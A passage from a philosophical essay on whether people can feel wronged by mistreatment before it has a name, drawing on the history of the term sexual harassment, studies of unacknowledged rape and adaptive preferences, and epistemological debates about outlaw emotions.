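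At that point they share what Fürst, adapting a term from David Chalmers, calls a *community relational* concept, which is roughly the concept of the feeling that people like us typically have when someone behaves in a certain way. Each woman can also connect it with her private concept by recognising that the feeling they all get is *this* one. Fürst thinks this connection is important because if the women only described the behaviour, for example "him trying to kiss me", someone could easily take it for flirting.

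The group can now look for a public concept, one that a person can learn without having had the feeling. The Ithaca organisers had considered "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job" before someone suggested "harassment". They wanted a term to cover a range of persistent behaviour, some of it subtle. Fürst says the feeling helps people reject candidates that leave something out. The candidates can also reveal things that the feeling doesn't. "Exploitation", for instance, draws attention to the boss's power. Sometimes people can extend an existing concept instead, as they did when they began to talk about bullying at work as well as at school.

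Fürst thinks people who are not victims can also take part. Using a distinction of Yuri Cath's, she says someone who has not had an experience can still partly understand it through similar ones. A man who has never faced sexual harassment may know what it is like to be intimidated by someone he can't risk offending, and that may be enough for him to see that harassment is harmful.

This is the most detailed account of how a concept could grow out of a feeling, and it fits the Ithaca story well. But the model works best if the women start with the same feeling, and the speakers at the speak-out did not all describe the same one. Susan Madar was angry but also flattered, Kate Harps blamed herself, and Connie Korbel shrugged it off. If they had compared only their feelings, they might have concluded that they had little in common, because what they shared was mostly what men had done to them.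 So the women probably used the men's behaviour to decide which feelings belonged together, as well as using their feelings to decide which behaviour did.

It is also unclear how much moral information Fürst thinks the feeling contains. She says that if the women left out what the experience was like, its normative aspect would be missing. Later she says that only the public concept captures the normative significance of what happened. She may mean that people can tell from the feeling that "flirting" leaves out something important, but not what it is. That is plausible, but a shy person might feel the same unease when someone she dislikes politely asks her to dinner, and a concept of that unease would not be a concept of a wrong.

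Fürst acknowledges that people may never attend to the feeling, because they have learned to distrust themselves or because they take the difficulty of describing an experience as a sign that there is nothing to describe. Scheman's example poses a worse problem, since however carefully Alice had attended to her feelings before she joined the group, she would have acquired phenomenal concepts of depression and guilt.

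Fürst agrees that having the public concept can change the feeling. A woman who learns that the law forbids what her boss is doing may become angrier and feel entitled to her anger. So Fürst's model is compatible with much of what Scheman says. Fürst mainly denies that the women had no way to think about their experience before they had the public concept.

### Habits of the body

People may also have ways of making sense of their situation that are not concepts. Philosophers who write about hermeneutical injustice usually describe its victims as lacking words, concepts or styles of speech. Ferguson (2025), in *What are Hermeneutical Resources?*, adds bodily skills, habits and ways of holding oneself.

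Ferguson draws on Iris Marion Young, who argued in a 1980 essay about throwing like a girl that many girls learn not to put their whole body into a throw because they have come to expect that they can't. The ball looks like a problem to them before they have formed any belief about it. Simone de Beauvoir had claimed more broadly that a girl who never feels her own strength becomes timid in general and accepts the world as she finds it. Ferguson also discusses practices that reverse this. Bat-Ami Bar On wrote about martial arts training, which can give a woman a body that is ready to fight, and Nancy Tuana wrote about the women's health movement, which taught women to examine themselves with a speculum. Tuana thought these women learned some anatomy and also came to trust their own authority about their bodies.

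A habit could do some of what a concept does. Lou Edelman could explain her imaginary line, but another woman might have had an equally firm sense of her own space and just stiffened or stepped back whenever her boss entered it. She would treat different intrusions alike without classifying them and, unlike the women Fürst describes, without thinking about her feelings.

But habits can also keep a person from noticing a wrong. A woman who has learned to take up as little room as possible may move aside for her boss without noticing. Most of Ferguson's cases are closer to this one, since they concern what people can't bring themselves to ask or attempt. These cases help explain why someone who does have a word for her treatment might never use it.

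Ferguson considers the objection that a bag over someone's head also stops her from learning things, yet is not a resource for interpretation. Ferguson replies that bodily habits affect which ideas and actions seem relevant or possible to a person, and that people can take up or unlearn these habits. This is a good reason to include habits in an account of how people understand themselves, but it does not show that a habit can present an act as *wrong*. Someone who stiffens at an unwelcome hand may also stiffen at a doctor's cold stethoscope, which does not wrong her.

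### People who have lost their emotion concepts

Philosophical examples nearly always involve adults with a full set of ordinary concepts, so they can't show what would remain without those concepts. Kristen Lindquist, Maria Gendron and colleagues investigated this in *Emotion Perception, but Not Affect Perception, Is Impaired with Semantic Memory Loss* (2014) by studying three patients with semantic dementia, a brain disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and things mean.

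The researchers gave each patient 36 photographs of happy, sad, angry, frightened, disgusted and neutral faces, and asked the patient to sort them into piles by what the people were feeling. The task required no emotion words. Healthy adults mostly separated the different emotions. The patients separated pleasant, unpleasant and neutral faces, but they mixed up the angry, frightened, disgusted and sad ones. They could still sort photographs by whose face it was, so their mistakes probably weren't caused just by trouble seeing the differences.

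This is striking because the unpleasant pile contains the emotions we would need to tell apart, including anger, the one closest to feeling wronged. If people without emotion concepts can recognise only that someone feels bad, then people need those concepts to recognise anger but not to recognise valence.

The study had only three patients, though, and semantic dementia may damage parts of the brain that process emotion in other ways. The patients were also looking at posed photographs of strangers. Someone who can't tell an angry face from a sad one could still fly into a rage when a nurse takes her handbag. And the disease destroys concepts as well as words, so the study does not show what a person can feel if she has the concept of anger but no word for the particular thing she is angry about.

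### Infants and four-year-olds

Infants are the other obvious group to study, because they have not yet learned the words. In *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that kept failing to climb a hill. One character then pushed it up from behind, and another pushed it back down. When they offered the babies both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. The preference disappeared when the shape had no eyes and did not move by itself, so the babies did not seem to choose the helper merely because they liked things that push upwards.

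Many people took this as evidence that humans evaluate behaviour morally before they can speak. But a much larger replication by the ManyBabies project did not find the effect. It tested 1,018 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months in 37 laboratories, and could use the results of 567. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) that 49 per cent chose the helper. In the version with a lifeless object, 56 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

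The replication used videos rather than a live puppet show, and babies may respond less to a screen. The preference might also be real but weaker than it looked in 2007, or develop later. Still, it would be unwise to base a theory on the original result. Even if the replication had confirmed it, it would have shown only that babies prefer to approach one character over another, which they can do without feeling that the hinderer has treated anyone badly.

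Research on fairness has produced more encouraging results with slightly older infants. In a typical experiment, an infant watches someone divide food or toys between two recipients, and researchers measure how long she looks at the outcome. Infants in their second year tend to look longer when the division is unequal, which suggests they did not expect it. In some studies they also prefer the person who shared equally. Luca Surian, Eugenio Parise and Alessandra Geraci reviewed this work in *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* (2025), and they take it to support the view that moral concepts appear very early.

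That conclusion would not support the view that people can detect wrongs through feeling without concepts. If infants have a concept of fairness, they lack only the word for it. Looking times are also weak evidence of any feeling. An infant may stare at an unequal division because it surprises her, just as she might stare at a ball that seems to pass through a wall.

Two studies from Michigan State University suggest that people can notice unfairness without treating it as a moral matter. *Unfairness isn't morally wrong to preschoolers (or adults) in most cases* (DeJong, 2026) reports that researchers gave four-year-olds and adults short stories and asked how serious each violation was. In some stories a person hurt someone or damaged property, and in others someone got less than other people did or broke a social rule such as a dress code. The four-year-olds rated unfairness more like breaking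 a social rule than like hurting someone. But when the researchers added that the person who got less was sad, the children rated the unfairness as serious as a moral violation.

Four-year-olds often say "No fair!", so they already had a label for what happened in the stories. Hearing about someone's sadness made more difference to them than having the label did. This partly supports the idea that distress helps people see a wrong, and it fits Shaun Nichols's view that moral rules forbid acts that upset us anyway.

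The children did not detect a wrong by feeling alone, however, because the researchers told them who was sad and why. When a wrong has no name, people have to work that out for themselves. The children also may not have been missing anything. The adults rated unfairness alongside social violations whether or not anyone was sad, and getting fewer resources than someone else is often not much of a wrong.

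### How far a feeling can go alone

The evidence that people can have a feeling without the concept is strongest for valence, which is how good or bad something feels. The dementia patients could still sort faces by valence, and on Nussbaum's account infants and animals can see things as good or bad for them. A person with no concept of a wrong could certainly feel bad when someone mistreated her.

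She could probably also feel an urge to get away or to push back. Friedrich thinks this distinguishes anger from disappointment, because an angry person perceives that she might change things by force, while a disappointed person is more resigned. Babies and animals withdraw from some things and struggle against others, so this difference does not seem to depend on moral concepts. The urge is more informative than valence, since it separates some of the feelings in the patients' unpleasant pile. But it does not distinguish a wrong from other obstacles, since people push back against a jammed door as well as a bully.

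To feel wronged, a person has to regard someone as at fault, and it is hard to see how she could do this with no idea of how people ought to treat one another. The idea may be very general, and she may not need a word for it. To recognise *which* wrong it is, she also has to see that a hand on her waist today is the same kind of wrong as last week's joke about her clothes, although they felt quite different, and that a medical examination that felt worse than both is not. A private concept would be enough for this, but nothing in the studies of patients or infants suggests that valence and an urge to get away would be enough.

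People learn to dread whoever has hurt them, but this only links a person with something unpleasant and does not identify that person as responsible for a wrong. A child who screams at the sight of the dentist has learned who hurt her, even though the dentist has not wronged her. So the fact that Wood asked for a transfer to another department, rather than for lighter duties, does not by itself show that her feeling identified someone who had wronged her.

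## Do people suffer from wrongs that they do not name?

Someone who has no concept of a wrong can still feel bad about it and want to get away, but she may not. Unnamed wrongs might upset people nearly always, sometimes or hardly ever, and we can't find out which by philosophical argument. The ideal evidence would be a record, made before anyone had named the wrong, of how people felt when it happened to them. A little evidence of this kind exists for sexual harassment. Most researchers have instead compared people who apply an existing label to their experience with people who don't, which is easier but answers a somewhat different question.

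### Letters from 1908

Mary Bularzik's *Sexual Harassment at the Workplace* quotes letters from working women about city life that *Harper's Bazaar* printed in 1908. A New York stenographer who signed herself G. E. D. answered a doctor's advertisement, and he offered her fifteen dollars a week. As she was leaving, he mentioned that his wife didn't care for motoring, so he would expect her to join him on pleasure trips. She never went back, and she was ill for two weeks. A shop clerk in Los Angeles wrote that men followed her home through the business district almost every evening, asking where she lived and whether she would like dinner. She was ashamed to go to the police because she thought "it must be my own fault in some way". Bularzik also quotes Elizabeth Hasanovitch, whose boss tried to rape her. Hasanovitch was too frightened to go back for her pay, and the thought of working for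 another man like him kept her awake.

The letter writers described their feelings more than sixty years before anyone coined the label, so it can't have influenced their memories. Their letters are good evidence that a wrong without a name can cause fear, shame and perhaps illness, but weak evidence of how often this happens, because Bularzik chose telling passages from letters that an editor had already selected for print. G. E. D. also blamed her illness on "hard work, suffering and discouragement", so the doctor may have been only part of the cause.

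The women also had other ideas for interpreting their experience. Attempted rape had a name in 1908, and the belief that a respectable woman doesn't attract such attention probably explains much of the clerk's shame. Bularzik says that Black women often understood sexual harassment as racism. This was still happening in the 1970s. Baker notes that Paulette Barnes and Margaret Miller, two of the Black women who brought the earliest lawsuits, first filed complaints of race discrimination as well as sex discrimination.

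Baker also describes a survey from August 1976, when the label was about a year old and few people had heard it. The Alliance Against Sexual Coercion, a Massachusetts group, wrote to more than 200 rape crisis centres and working women's organisations to ask about sexual assault connected with work. Every organisation that replied had received calls about it, but few had any information to offer the callers and none had a programme to help them. So women were upset enough to ask for help with a problem that the organisations they called were not set up to handle.

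### The first surveys

In 1975, Lin Farley's programme at Cornell gave a questionnaire to women at the Ithaca speak-out and to women in a civil service union in Binghamton, New York, who were unfamiliar with sexual harassment as an issue. Nemy reported that more than 70 per cent of the 185 women who replied had experienced some form of it, and 92 per cent thought it was a serious problem. About a third said they had ignored the behaviour or tried to pretend it wasn't happening. In three-quarters of those cases, it continued or got worse.

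The Binghamton women are the most interesting because they were recalling things that had happened to them before anyone had a name for such treatment. But Nemy did not separate their answers from those of the women at the speak-out, who cared enough about the subject to come out on a wet Sunday afternoon. Nemy's figures also cover what men did and how women responded, not how the women felt. A woman who pretends that nothing is happening might be indifferent or very upset. Janet Oestreich, a student who had worked as a clerk, told Nemy about a boss who pinched her, propositioned her and told her she was taking it too seriously. She stayed because she needed the money, and called it "six months of pure hell".

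*Sex Discrimination and the Sexually Charged Work Environment*, a law review article by Rossein from around 1980, summarises a study by Peggy Crull of 92 women who had asked the Working Women's Institute for help. Ninety-six per cent reported psychological symptoms, such as fear, anger, nervousness or a sense of powerlessness. Sixty-three per cent reported physical ones, including headaches, nausea and changes in weight, and some had symptoms severe enough that they sought treatment. Forty-two per cent had resigned and another 24 per cent had lost their jobs. These results closely match Carmita Wood's story, but Crull studied only women who were already looking for help, so nearly all of them were bound to be distressed. They must also have known the label by then, because without it they would hardly have known whom to call.

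A survey of women who worked for the State of Illinois avoided the first problem by sampling the workforce. The organisers sent out 4,859 questionnaires and got 1,495 back. Fifty-nine per cent of the women who replied reported at least one incident. But Rossein mentions in a footnote that the organisers asked only about unwanted sexual attention that made the woman feel humiliated or threatened. The result shows that this kind of distress was common. It can't show how often such conduct causes no distress, because a woman who felt neither humiliated nor threatened by it would have correctly reported nothing.

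### Women who do not call it harassment

Psychologists later found it better to ask about particular kinds of behaviour without using the label. In the Sexual Experiences Questionnaire, for example, a woman says how often various things have happened to her at work, and only afterwards whether anyone has sexually harassed her. By the late 1990s, researchers were finding that only about 20 to 30 per cent of women who had experienced harassing behaviour called it sexual harassment.

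In 1999, Vicki Magley, Charles Hulin, Louise Fitzgerald and Michelle DeNardo tested whether harassed women fare differently if they call their experience harassment. They concluded that harassed women report worse outcomes than women who were not harassed, whether or not they use the label. *Labeling sexual harassment in the military* (Munson and colleagues, 2001) repeated the analysis with about 28,000 men and women from the armed forces.

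Both teams used discriminant analysis, which finds the combination of measures that best separates several groups of people, then the next best combination, and so on. In the military sample, the best combination ordered the groups by how often their members had been harassed. A second combination separated those who used the label from those who didn't, but it accounted for much less of the variation. Munson and colleagues concluded that labelling was of "marginal meaningfulness" for people's working lives. Even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a sample this large, so the small size of the label's contribution matters more than its statistical significance.

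This is probably the best evidence that distress doesn't depend on a label. The women who never used the label should have been much better off if it caused most of the harm, as people sometimes suggest when they complain that feminists teach women to feel like victims.

The studies have two limits, though. People reported the harassment and its effects at about the same time, so someone who was miserable for other reasons might have remembered more incidents. And a person can be less satisfied with her job, or more anxious, without thinking that anyone has wronged her. A woman who says her supervisor is "just a creep" has rejected the label but clearly blames the supervisor, while another may think only that she isn't suited to the work. The results are therefore much better evidence that unlabelled harassment causes distress than that it makes people feel wronged.

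### Rape that survivors call something else

Researchers have used a similar method to study rape. They describe an act, such as intercourse that a man obtained by force, and ask women whether it has happened to them and, if so, what they would call it. The psychologist Mary Koss used the term "unacknowledged rape" for an experience that meets the researchers' definition but that the woman doesn't call rape.

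*Meta-Analysis of the Prevalence of Unacknowledged Rape* (Wilson and Miller, 2016) combined 28 studies, with 5,917 female survivors in all. On average, 60.4 per cent of them did not acknowledge the rape (95 per cent confidence interval 55.0 to 65.6). Many spoke of "bad sex" or a "miscommunication" instead. The figure varied widely between samples; it was 27.6 per cent in one and 88.2 per cent in another. It was also higher among college students (62.7 per cent) than in other groups (50.0 per cent). Wilson and Miller suggest that this is because the students' experiences were more recent, and many women come to acknowledge a rape only gradually.

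A woman may think that she was wronged without calling what happened rape. In several of the studies, researchers counted a rape as unacknowledged if the woman said that she did not feel victimised, that she was the victim of a serious miscommunication, or that she was the victim of some crime other than rape. But a woman who thinks that a man has committed a crime against her feels wronged, whatever she calls the crime. Grouping these answers together mixes women who use a different label with women who may have no complaint.

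This may be one reason why the findings on distress are so inconsistent. Wilson and Miller discuss four studies of college women. Layman, Gidycz and Lynn (1996, 85 survivors) and Littleton and colleagues (2006, 256 survivors) found more symptoms of post-traumatic stress among women who acknowledged the rape. Botta and Pingree (1997, 123 survivors) found that women who acknowledged it had fewer difficulties. McMullin and White (2006) found no difference, but with only 96 survivors they could easily have missed one. A later comparison of low-income women outside universities also found no significant difference in depression or bodily complaints. In another paper some years after the meta-analysis, Wilson still called the literature mixed.

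Women who acknowledge a rape might have more symptoms for at least two reasons, even if the word itself does them no harm. Women are more likely to acknowledge a violent rape, as Wilson and Miller point out, and the violence could account for the symptoms. Distress may also lead women to call the experience rape. A woman who can't sleep has more reason to tell a friend what happened, and the friend may be the one who says it was rape. Researchers would need to follow the same women over several years to separate these explanations, and very few have done so.

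Littleton, Rhatigan and Axsom (2007) reviewed the research in *Unacknowledged Rape* and concluded that women who don't call their experience rape may well find its consequences distressing too. Wilson and Miller warn therapists that a patient may be depressed because of a rape that she blames on herself, and that a checklist that uses the word "rape" won't reveal this.

Everyone in these studies lived in a society that had the words "rape" and "sexual harassment", so the studies are about experiences that people did not label, rather than wrongs that nobody had named. This makes it risky to apply the results to someone like Wood. A student who decides that "rape" is the wrong word for what happened may find some comfort in that decision, but Wood could not have made the same decision about "sexual harassment" in 1974. The student's friends, however, may already understand what happened to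 her and be kind to her, whereas Wood had to explain herself to officials who did not understand.

The difference may be smaller for some women. *Rape Myths and Domestic Abuse Myths as Hermeneutical Injustices* (2016) argues that victims who accept myths about rape lack the concepts they need to make sense of what happened to them, even though other people have those concepts. If a woman who was raped by her boyfriend believes that a rapist is always a stranger with a weapon, her idea of rape doesn't cover what he did, and she is not much better off than if the word didn't exist.

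### When the feeling is missing

The evidence so far mostly concerns people who felt something. Cathy Edmondson, a nurse whom Nemy interviewed, was overwhelmed at first by harassment from doctors, but said that "you accept it as an everyday thing and learn to work with it". If people can get used to a wrong this way, the worst cases might cause the least distress.

Ravish and Sharma argue in *The Injustice of Not Feeling Wronged* that something like this happens to many women whose husbands rape them. Some victims don't sense that anything is wrong, but they think Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice assumes that the victim does and lacks only the means to understand it. Ravish and Sharma call the loss of this sense *experiential injustice* and describe three ways it can come about.

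Trauma can keep a woman from feeling wronged. She may go numb during an assault or seem to watch herself from outside, and if this happens often enough, she may stop getting the bodily signals that something is wrong. Another cause is adaptive numbing, in which she learns to mute her reactions because resisting would bring punishment and she has nowhere else to go. Ravish and Sharma say that such a woman stops feeling wronged because "she can no longer afford to feel otherwise", not because she has decided that her husband is right. The third is internalised norms. If she has learned that a good wife submits and forgives, refusing may seem selfish to her, and she may feel guilty instead of angry. The three can reinforce one another, since it is easier to accept something as a duty when it no longer hurts.

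*Tracking the Epistemic Harms of Marital Rape*, by the same authors, stresses that a woman in this position may have all the concepts she needs. She knows what rape is and condemns it in general, but her own experience doesn't strike her as a violation. If this is right, teaching her the term "marital rape" may help her very little. She would first have to recover the ability to feel that something is wrong, and to trust that feeling. This is nearly the reverse of the model in which women start from a shared feeling and work towards a name.

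Ravish and Sharma's argument is mainly conceptual, and they rely on what survivors commonly say rather than on measurements of how many women feel this way. The three mechanisms also seem to have rather different effects. A woman who feels guilty about refusing her husband has a strong moral feeling, not numbness, but it is aimed at the wrong person, as it was with the women at the speak-out who blamed themselves. It is hard to say whether she has lost the capacity to feel wronged or just has false beliefs about what her husband is entitled to. If she just has false beliefs, her case looks more like ordinary hermeneutical injustice than Ravish and Sharma suggest, and correcting those beliefs might bring the anger back.

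Numbness is also different from contentment. A woman who feels nothing when her husband touches her is still reacting in a way, and a doctor might well recognise her numbness as a symptom. Julie Friedman's report on the speak-out for the organisers' newsletter, *Speak Out Draws Tears and Anger* (1975), said that women there uncovered "feelings they had long since buried". If her description is accurate, some of those women had seemed untroubled for years but were not. This is difficult to check, because people who reinterpret their past at an emotional gathering may also come to remember feelings they didn't have.

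### The widows of Singur

The economist Amartya Sen made a related point about complaints in general in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). He cited a survey that a public health institute carried out in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows said they were ill or in "indifferent" health. The contrast was even sharper for indifferent health alone, which depends more on a person's own impression than a definite illness does, with 45.6 per cent of widowers and no widows reporting it.

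Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, so it is very unlikely that nearly all of them were in better health than the men. Sen thought they had come to accept their condition as normal. Philosophers call this an *adaptive preference* when it affects what people want. Jon Elster's well-known illustration is the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Sen used such cases to argue that we shouldn't measure how well people's lives are going by how satisfied they are, because people with very little hope often learn to be satisfied with what they have.

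He later pointed to a similar pattern between Indian states. People in Kerala, who lived longest, reported much more illness than people in Bihar, who died much younger. Kerala also had better schools and more doctors, so people there had probably learned to notice symptoms and expect treatment.

The Singur survey recorded what people said to an interviewer, which may not have been what they felt. A widow who depended on her husband's relatives had good reasons not to complain in front of them. Bina Agarwal made a broader criticism in 1997, arguing that women who seem to accept their position have often realized that protest would be useless, and that many resist in secret, for instance by hiding money from their husbands. If this was true of the widows, they were distressed, but anyone who relied on what they said would have missed it.

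Sen's example also concerns ill health, which is a harm but not necessarily a wrong. That arguably makes it more worrying, because aches and fevers are among the most noticeable things a person can feel, and interpreting them doesn't require a theory of society. If people can stop reporting those, they can presumably stop reporting resentment at treatment that everyone around them considers normal.

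### Believing that the system is fair

System justification theory, which John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994, is one psychological explanation of what dampens resentment. According to the theory, people are motivated to see their social arrangements as fair and legitimate, sometimes even when those arrangements disadvantage them. Believing that society is fair may bring some relief, because it is unpleasant to believe that one lives in an unjust society and can do little about it.

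Cheryl Wakslak, Jost and colleagues tested this in two studies in 2007. In one, people who more strongly endorsed the existing system felt less moral outrage about inequality and gave less support to helping disadvantaged people. In the other, an experiment, some participants read stories about people who rose from rags to riches, which reduced their outrage, their other negative feelings and their willingness to help. In both studies, lower outrage, rather than lower guilt or general bad feeling, explained the lower support for helping.

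The experiment shows that a belief about fairness can specifically affect how wrong something feels. Someone who thinks that anyone can succeed by working hard may still be sorry that her neighbour is poor, but she is less likely to think that anyone has wronged her neighbour. P. F. Strawson made a similar point about excuses, which can remove resentment without removing the pain.

But the participants were reacting to inequality in general, often as it affected other people, and a few minutes of reading can't reproduce the effect of a lifetime of being told that one's boss is only joking. Some versions of the theory also predict that oppressed people are usually the system's most loyal defenders, but Mark Brandt found little support for this when he tested it in 2013 with survey data from more than 150,000 people. People at the bottom often resent their position. Brandt's results are still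 compatible with the more cautious claim that they would resent it more if they thought it less legitimate.

### Wrongs that nobody notices

A victim may also feel nothing because she doesn't know what is happening. If a landlord hides a camera in a tenant's bedroom and she never finds out, he wrongs her every night without her feeling anything. More sensitivity or self-trust wouldn't help her, because she has nothing to react to.

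Some victims find out later. Kate Wilson, a British environmental activist, was in a relationship for more than a year with a man she knew as Mark Stone. In 2010 she learned that he was Mark Kennedy, an undercover police officer whose job had been to spy on activists. A tribunal ruled in 2021 that the police had violated her human rights. The violation took place during the relationship, but she could only be distressed about it years later. A record of her feelings at the time might have suggested that she was being treated well.

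Cases like this count against defining a wrong partly by the victim's feelings. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon wrote that, politically, she calls it rape whenever a woman has sex and feels violated. This is a good way to take women's reactions seriously, but as a definition it would leave out a woman who was unconscious and never learned what a man had done to her, as well as the wives that Ravish and Sharma describe.

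Distress is therefore much better evidence of a wrong than its absence is evidence that nothing is wrong. Sexual harassment made women frightened, ashamed and ill long before it had a name, and women who are harassed today but don't call it that still seem to be worse off for it. But when a wrong has gone on for generations, its victims may have learned not to mind it, or at least not to say so, and their silence is very weak evidence of how they are being treated.

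## When should a feeling be trusted against everything a person believes?

Distress often follows wrongs that people can't name, but a woman can't tell from this what to make of her own distress, especially when nearly everything else she believes counts against it. Silva invented a case to show the difficulty. Raquel lives in a sexist society that has no concept of sexual harassment. On a night out, a man she doesn't know squeezes part of her body, smiles at her when she turns around, and walks away. Some of her friends excitedly tell her to go and talk to him, while others are jealous. Raquel believes she ought to be flattered, and to some extent she is. But she also feels uneasy and angry, and these feelings lead her to believe that what the man did was not OK.

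Raquel is surely right about the man, but her belief could be justified or just a lucky guess. Silva argues that neither of the usual theories of how emotions support beliefs can explain why it would be justified.

### Why Raquel's belief is hard to justify

On the *motivational view*, whose main defender is Michael Brady, emotions help by making people look for reasons. Raquel's anger holds her attention, and she may start to wonder why she reacted so differently from her friends. If she finds good reasons for her anger, they will justify her belief. She will also understand why the man's behaviour was wrong, which Brady values more than merely knowing that it was. But Silva points out that Raquel would have to search using her existing beliefs, which make a squeeze look like a compliment. Brady describes the search mainly as something people do by themselves, but Raquel may need long conversations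 with other women, and her belief remains unjustified until she finds good reasons for her anger.

The *justificatory view* has gained many supporters in recent years, as Harrison notes in *Affective justification* (2021). On this view, Raquel's anger supports her belief directly, even if she doesn't know why the act was wrong or what kind of wrong it was. But this support is provisional, like the support her eyes give her for believing that a ball is red. If someone tells her that a red lamp is shining on the ball, she has a *defeater*, a consideration that cancels that support.

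Silva's argument starts from this proviso. Her first premise is that, on the justificatory view, emotions directly support beliefs about value unless there is a defeater. Her second is that outlaw emotions always come with defeaters. Raquel believes that the man's attention was desirable, which gives her a reason to think her new belief is false (a *rebutting* defeater). She may also have been taught that women's emotions are irrational, which gives her a reason to distrust the source of the belief (an *undercutting* defeater). Silva concludes that, on the justificatory view, something always defeats the beliefs that outlaw emotions support. This is embarrassing for defenders of the view such as Christine Tappolet, who have cited outlaw emotions as one of its successes.

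A defender could drop the proviso about defeaters, but then emotions would have more authority than eyesight. The defender could instead require Raquel to have independent evidence that her anger is reliable, but then the anger would no longer support anything by itself. Silva thinks attacking the second premise is more promising. Perhaps Raquel's sexist beliefs are unjustified, and an unjustified belief can't defeat anything.

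Internalists, who think that justification depends only on what is in a person's mind, could say that Raquel's sexist beliefs are unjustified because they wouldn't survive careful reflection. Silva replies that they probably would, since Raquel would be reflecting using other beliefs from the same source. Marilyn Friedman's housewife had the same problem. The internalist could instead say that a belief can defeat an outlaw emotion only if it would survive reflection, research and years of consciousness-raising. This condition looks designed to produce the right answer, and it might not even do so, since a woman could go through all of this and still think it is good to be a housewife. It also seems to imply that if we ever give up a belief, we were never justified in holding it.

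Internalists could also reply that Raquel already has better reasons for her anger than for feeling flattered, but hasn't noticed them. Silva grants that Raquel must have some reason for her anger, or it would be a mystery. But most of what Raquel believes and feels supports feeling flattered, which is why her anger counts as an outlaw emotion.

Externalists think that justification also depends on how a person is connected to the world. They can say that people in a sexist society form beliefs about gender unreliably, so those beliefs are unjustified however sensible they seem. Silva objects that many of these beliefs are true. Sally Haslanger has argued that where men dominate, women really are more submissive than men, and people are justified in believing so. Raquel has learned many truths about gender from the people around her, including that male strangers squeeze women on nights out.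 The same people taught her, in the same way, that this is flattering, so she may be justified in believing that too, even though it is false.

This is the least convincing step in Silva's argument. People can be reliable about what happens but not about what is acceptable, just as a fisherman may understand the tides but not the causes of fever. Raquel has used either one reliable method or two methods, one of them unreliable, depending on how finely we divide methods, and externalists have never agreed on how to do that.

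### Does Silva's answer assume what we want to find out?

Silva herself accepts that Raquel's sexist beliefs may be justified but denies that they can defeat the belief her anger supports. She starts from standpoint theory's claim that oppressed people are more reliable than others about their own oppression. She suggests this is partly because their position makes them emotionally sensitive to things others miss. She adds that emotions are partly insulated from belief, which is why people can fear flying even when they know the statistics. In a society full of false beliefs, this insulation may make emotion a better guide than reasoning.

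Silva sees that this isn't enough, because Raquel's pride is an emotion too. So she proposes that a conflicting belief can defeat an outlaw belief only if it is justified and disproportionately common among people well placed to know. The belief that there is nothing wrong with squeezing a strange woman is presumably more common among men, so it can't defeat Raquel's outlaw belief. The rule also covers the reverse case, in which someone with egalitarian beliefs feels disgust at a social group. Egalitarian beliefs are more common among people well placed to know about prejudice, so they defeat whatever belief the disgust supports.

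To use this rule, however, we need to know who is oppressed and in what respect. That is easy for a philosopher writing about Raquel in 2021. In Raquel's own society, people might know that men have more power without suspecting that a squeeze in a bar has anything to do with it. Silva could reply that nobody has to use the rule, because Raquel is justified as long as the facts about her society fit it. This is consistent, but it means we can tell which feelings deserved trust only after we have settled what counts as oppression. Silva more or less concedes this in a note, where she says her account doesn't explain how anyone, including the person herself, could distinguish fitting outlaw emotions from unfitting ones.

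The rule can also give the wrong answer when we do know who is oppressed. If the widows of Singur meant what they said about their health, the belief that they were well enough was more common among them than among the less deprived widowers. Under the rule, a widow who felt that something was wrong with how she lived would then have had a good defeater for that feeling. Silva acknowledges that oppression can give people false beliefs about themselves, but her rule still counts those beliefs.

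Insulation from belief has drawbacks too. An emotion that is unaffected by a person's false beliefs will also be unaffected by her true ones. And even if her current beliefs don't affect the emotion, her upbringing may have shaped it, as it presumably shaped Raquel's pride.

It may be better to accept Silva's conclusion, though she finds it unsatisfying because the outlaw belief would then always lose. The feeling can still count for something when the belief loses. If Raquel was nearly certain that the squeeze was harmless, her anger can make her much less certain without making it reasonable to conclude that he wronged her. She would then have a good reason to start the kind of search Brady describes, and to start it with a more open mind.

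### The guest who just knew

Srinivasan (2020), in *Radical Externalism*, is more willing to say that people in this position have knowledge. In one of her cases, Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at a white friend's home. The friend's father is welcoming and generous with the wine, and he asks Nour about herself. She goes home unable to shake the conviction that he is racist against Arabs, but when she goes over the evening, she can't identify anything he did that would show it. He is in fact racist, and Nour has unconsciously picked up subtle signs of it.

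Srinivasan thinks that Nour knows her host is racist, because Nour's belief depends reliably on the truth. She compares Nour with Laurence BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman, who suddenly believes, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought Norman's belief was irrational, since to Norman it is only a hunch. Nour's belief seems much better, although she can't explain it either. Srinivasan suggests that when false beliefs help to oppress people, we care less about whether someone has been conscientious and more about whether she can see through those beliefs.

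Srinivasan and Silva disagree about cases like Radha's. In Srinivasan's example, Radha's husband beats her regularly. Radha has thought hard about it and believes she deserves it, and her parents, elders and friends agree. Srinivasan says that this excuses Radha's belief but doesn't justify it. If that is right, Raquel's sexist beliefs are also unjustified, and the externalist can answer Silva's argument. But Radha's feelings don't help her, because her shame and remorse come from the same illusion as her belief.

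Nour's case is also less like Raquel's than it first appears, because Nour already has the concept of racism. Srinivasan says that she must have learned it, directly or indirectly, from people who had organised against the dominant view. Nour only had to notice another instance of something already named, whereas Raquel has to work with something much vaguer.

Srinivasan also stipulates that Nour is reliable. She imagines a second guest who has exactly the same experience but whose host is just socially awkward, and she says this guest's belief is not justified. Wolfgang Schwarz says he can hear more than one sense of "justified", which seems right. The two women differ in Srinivasan's sense, but neither can tell which of them she is, so the difference can't help either of them decide whether to go back.

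### Huckleberry Finn and the slave hunters

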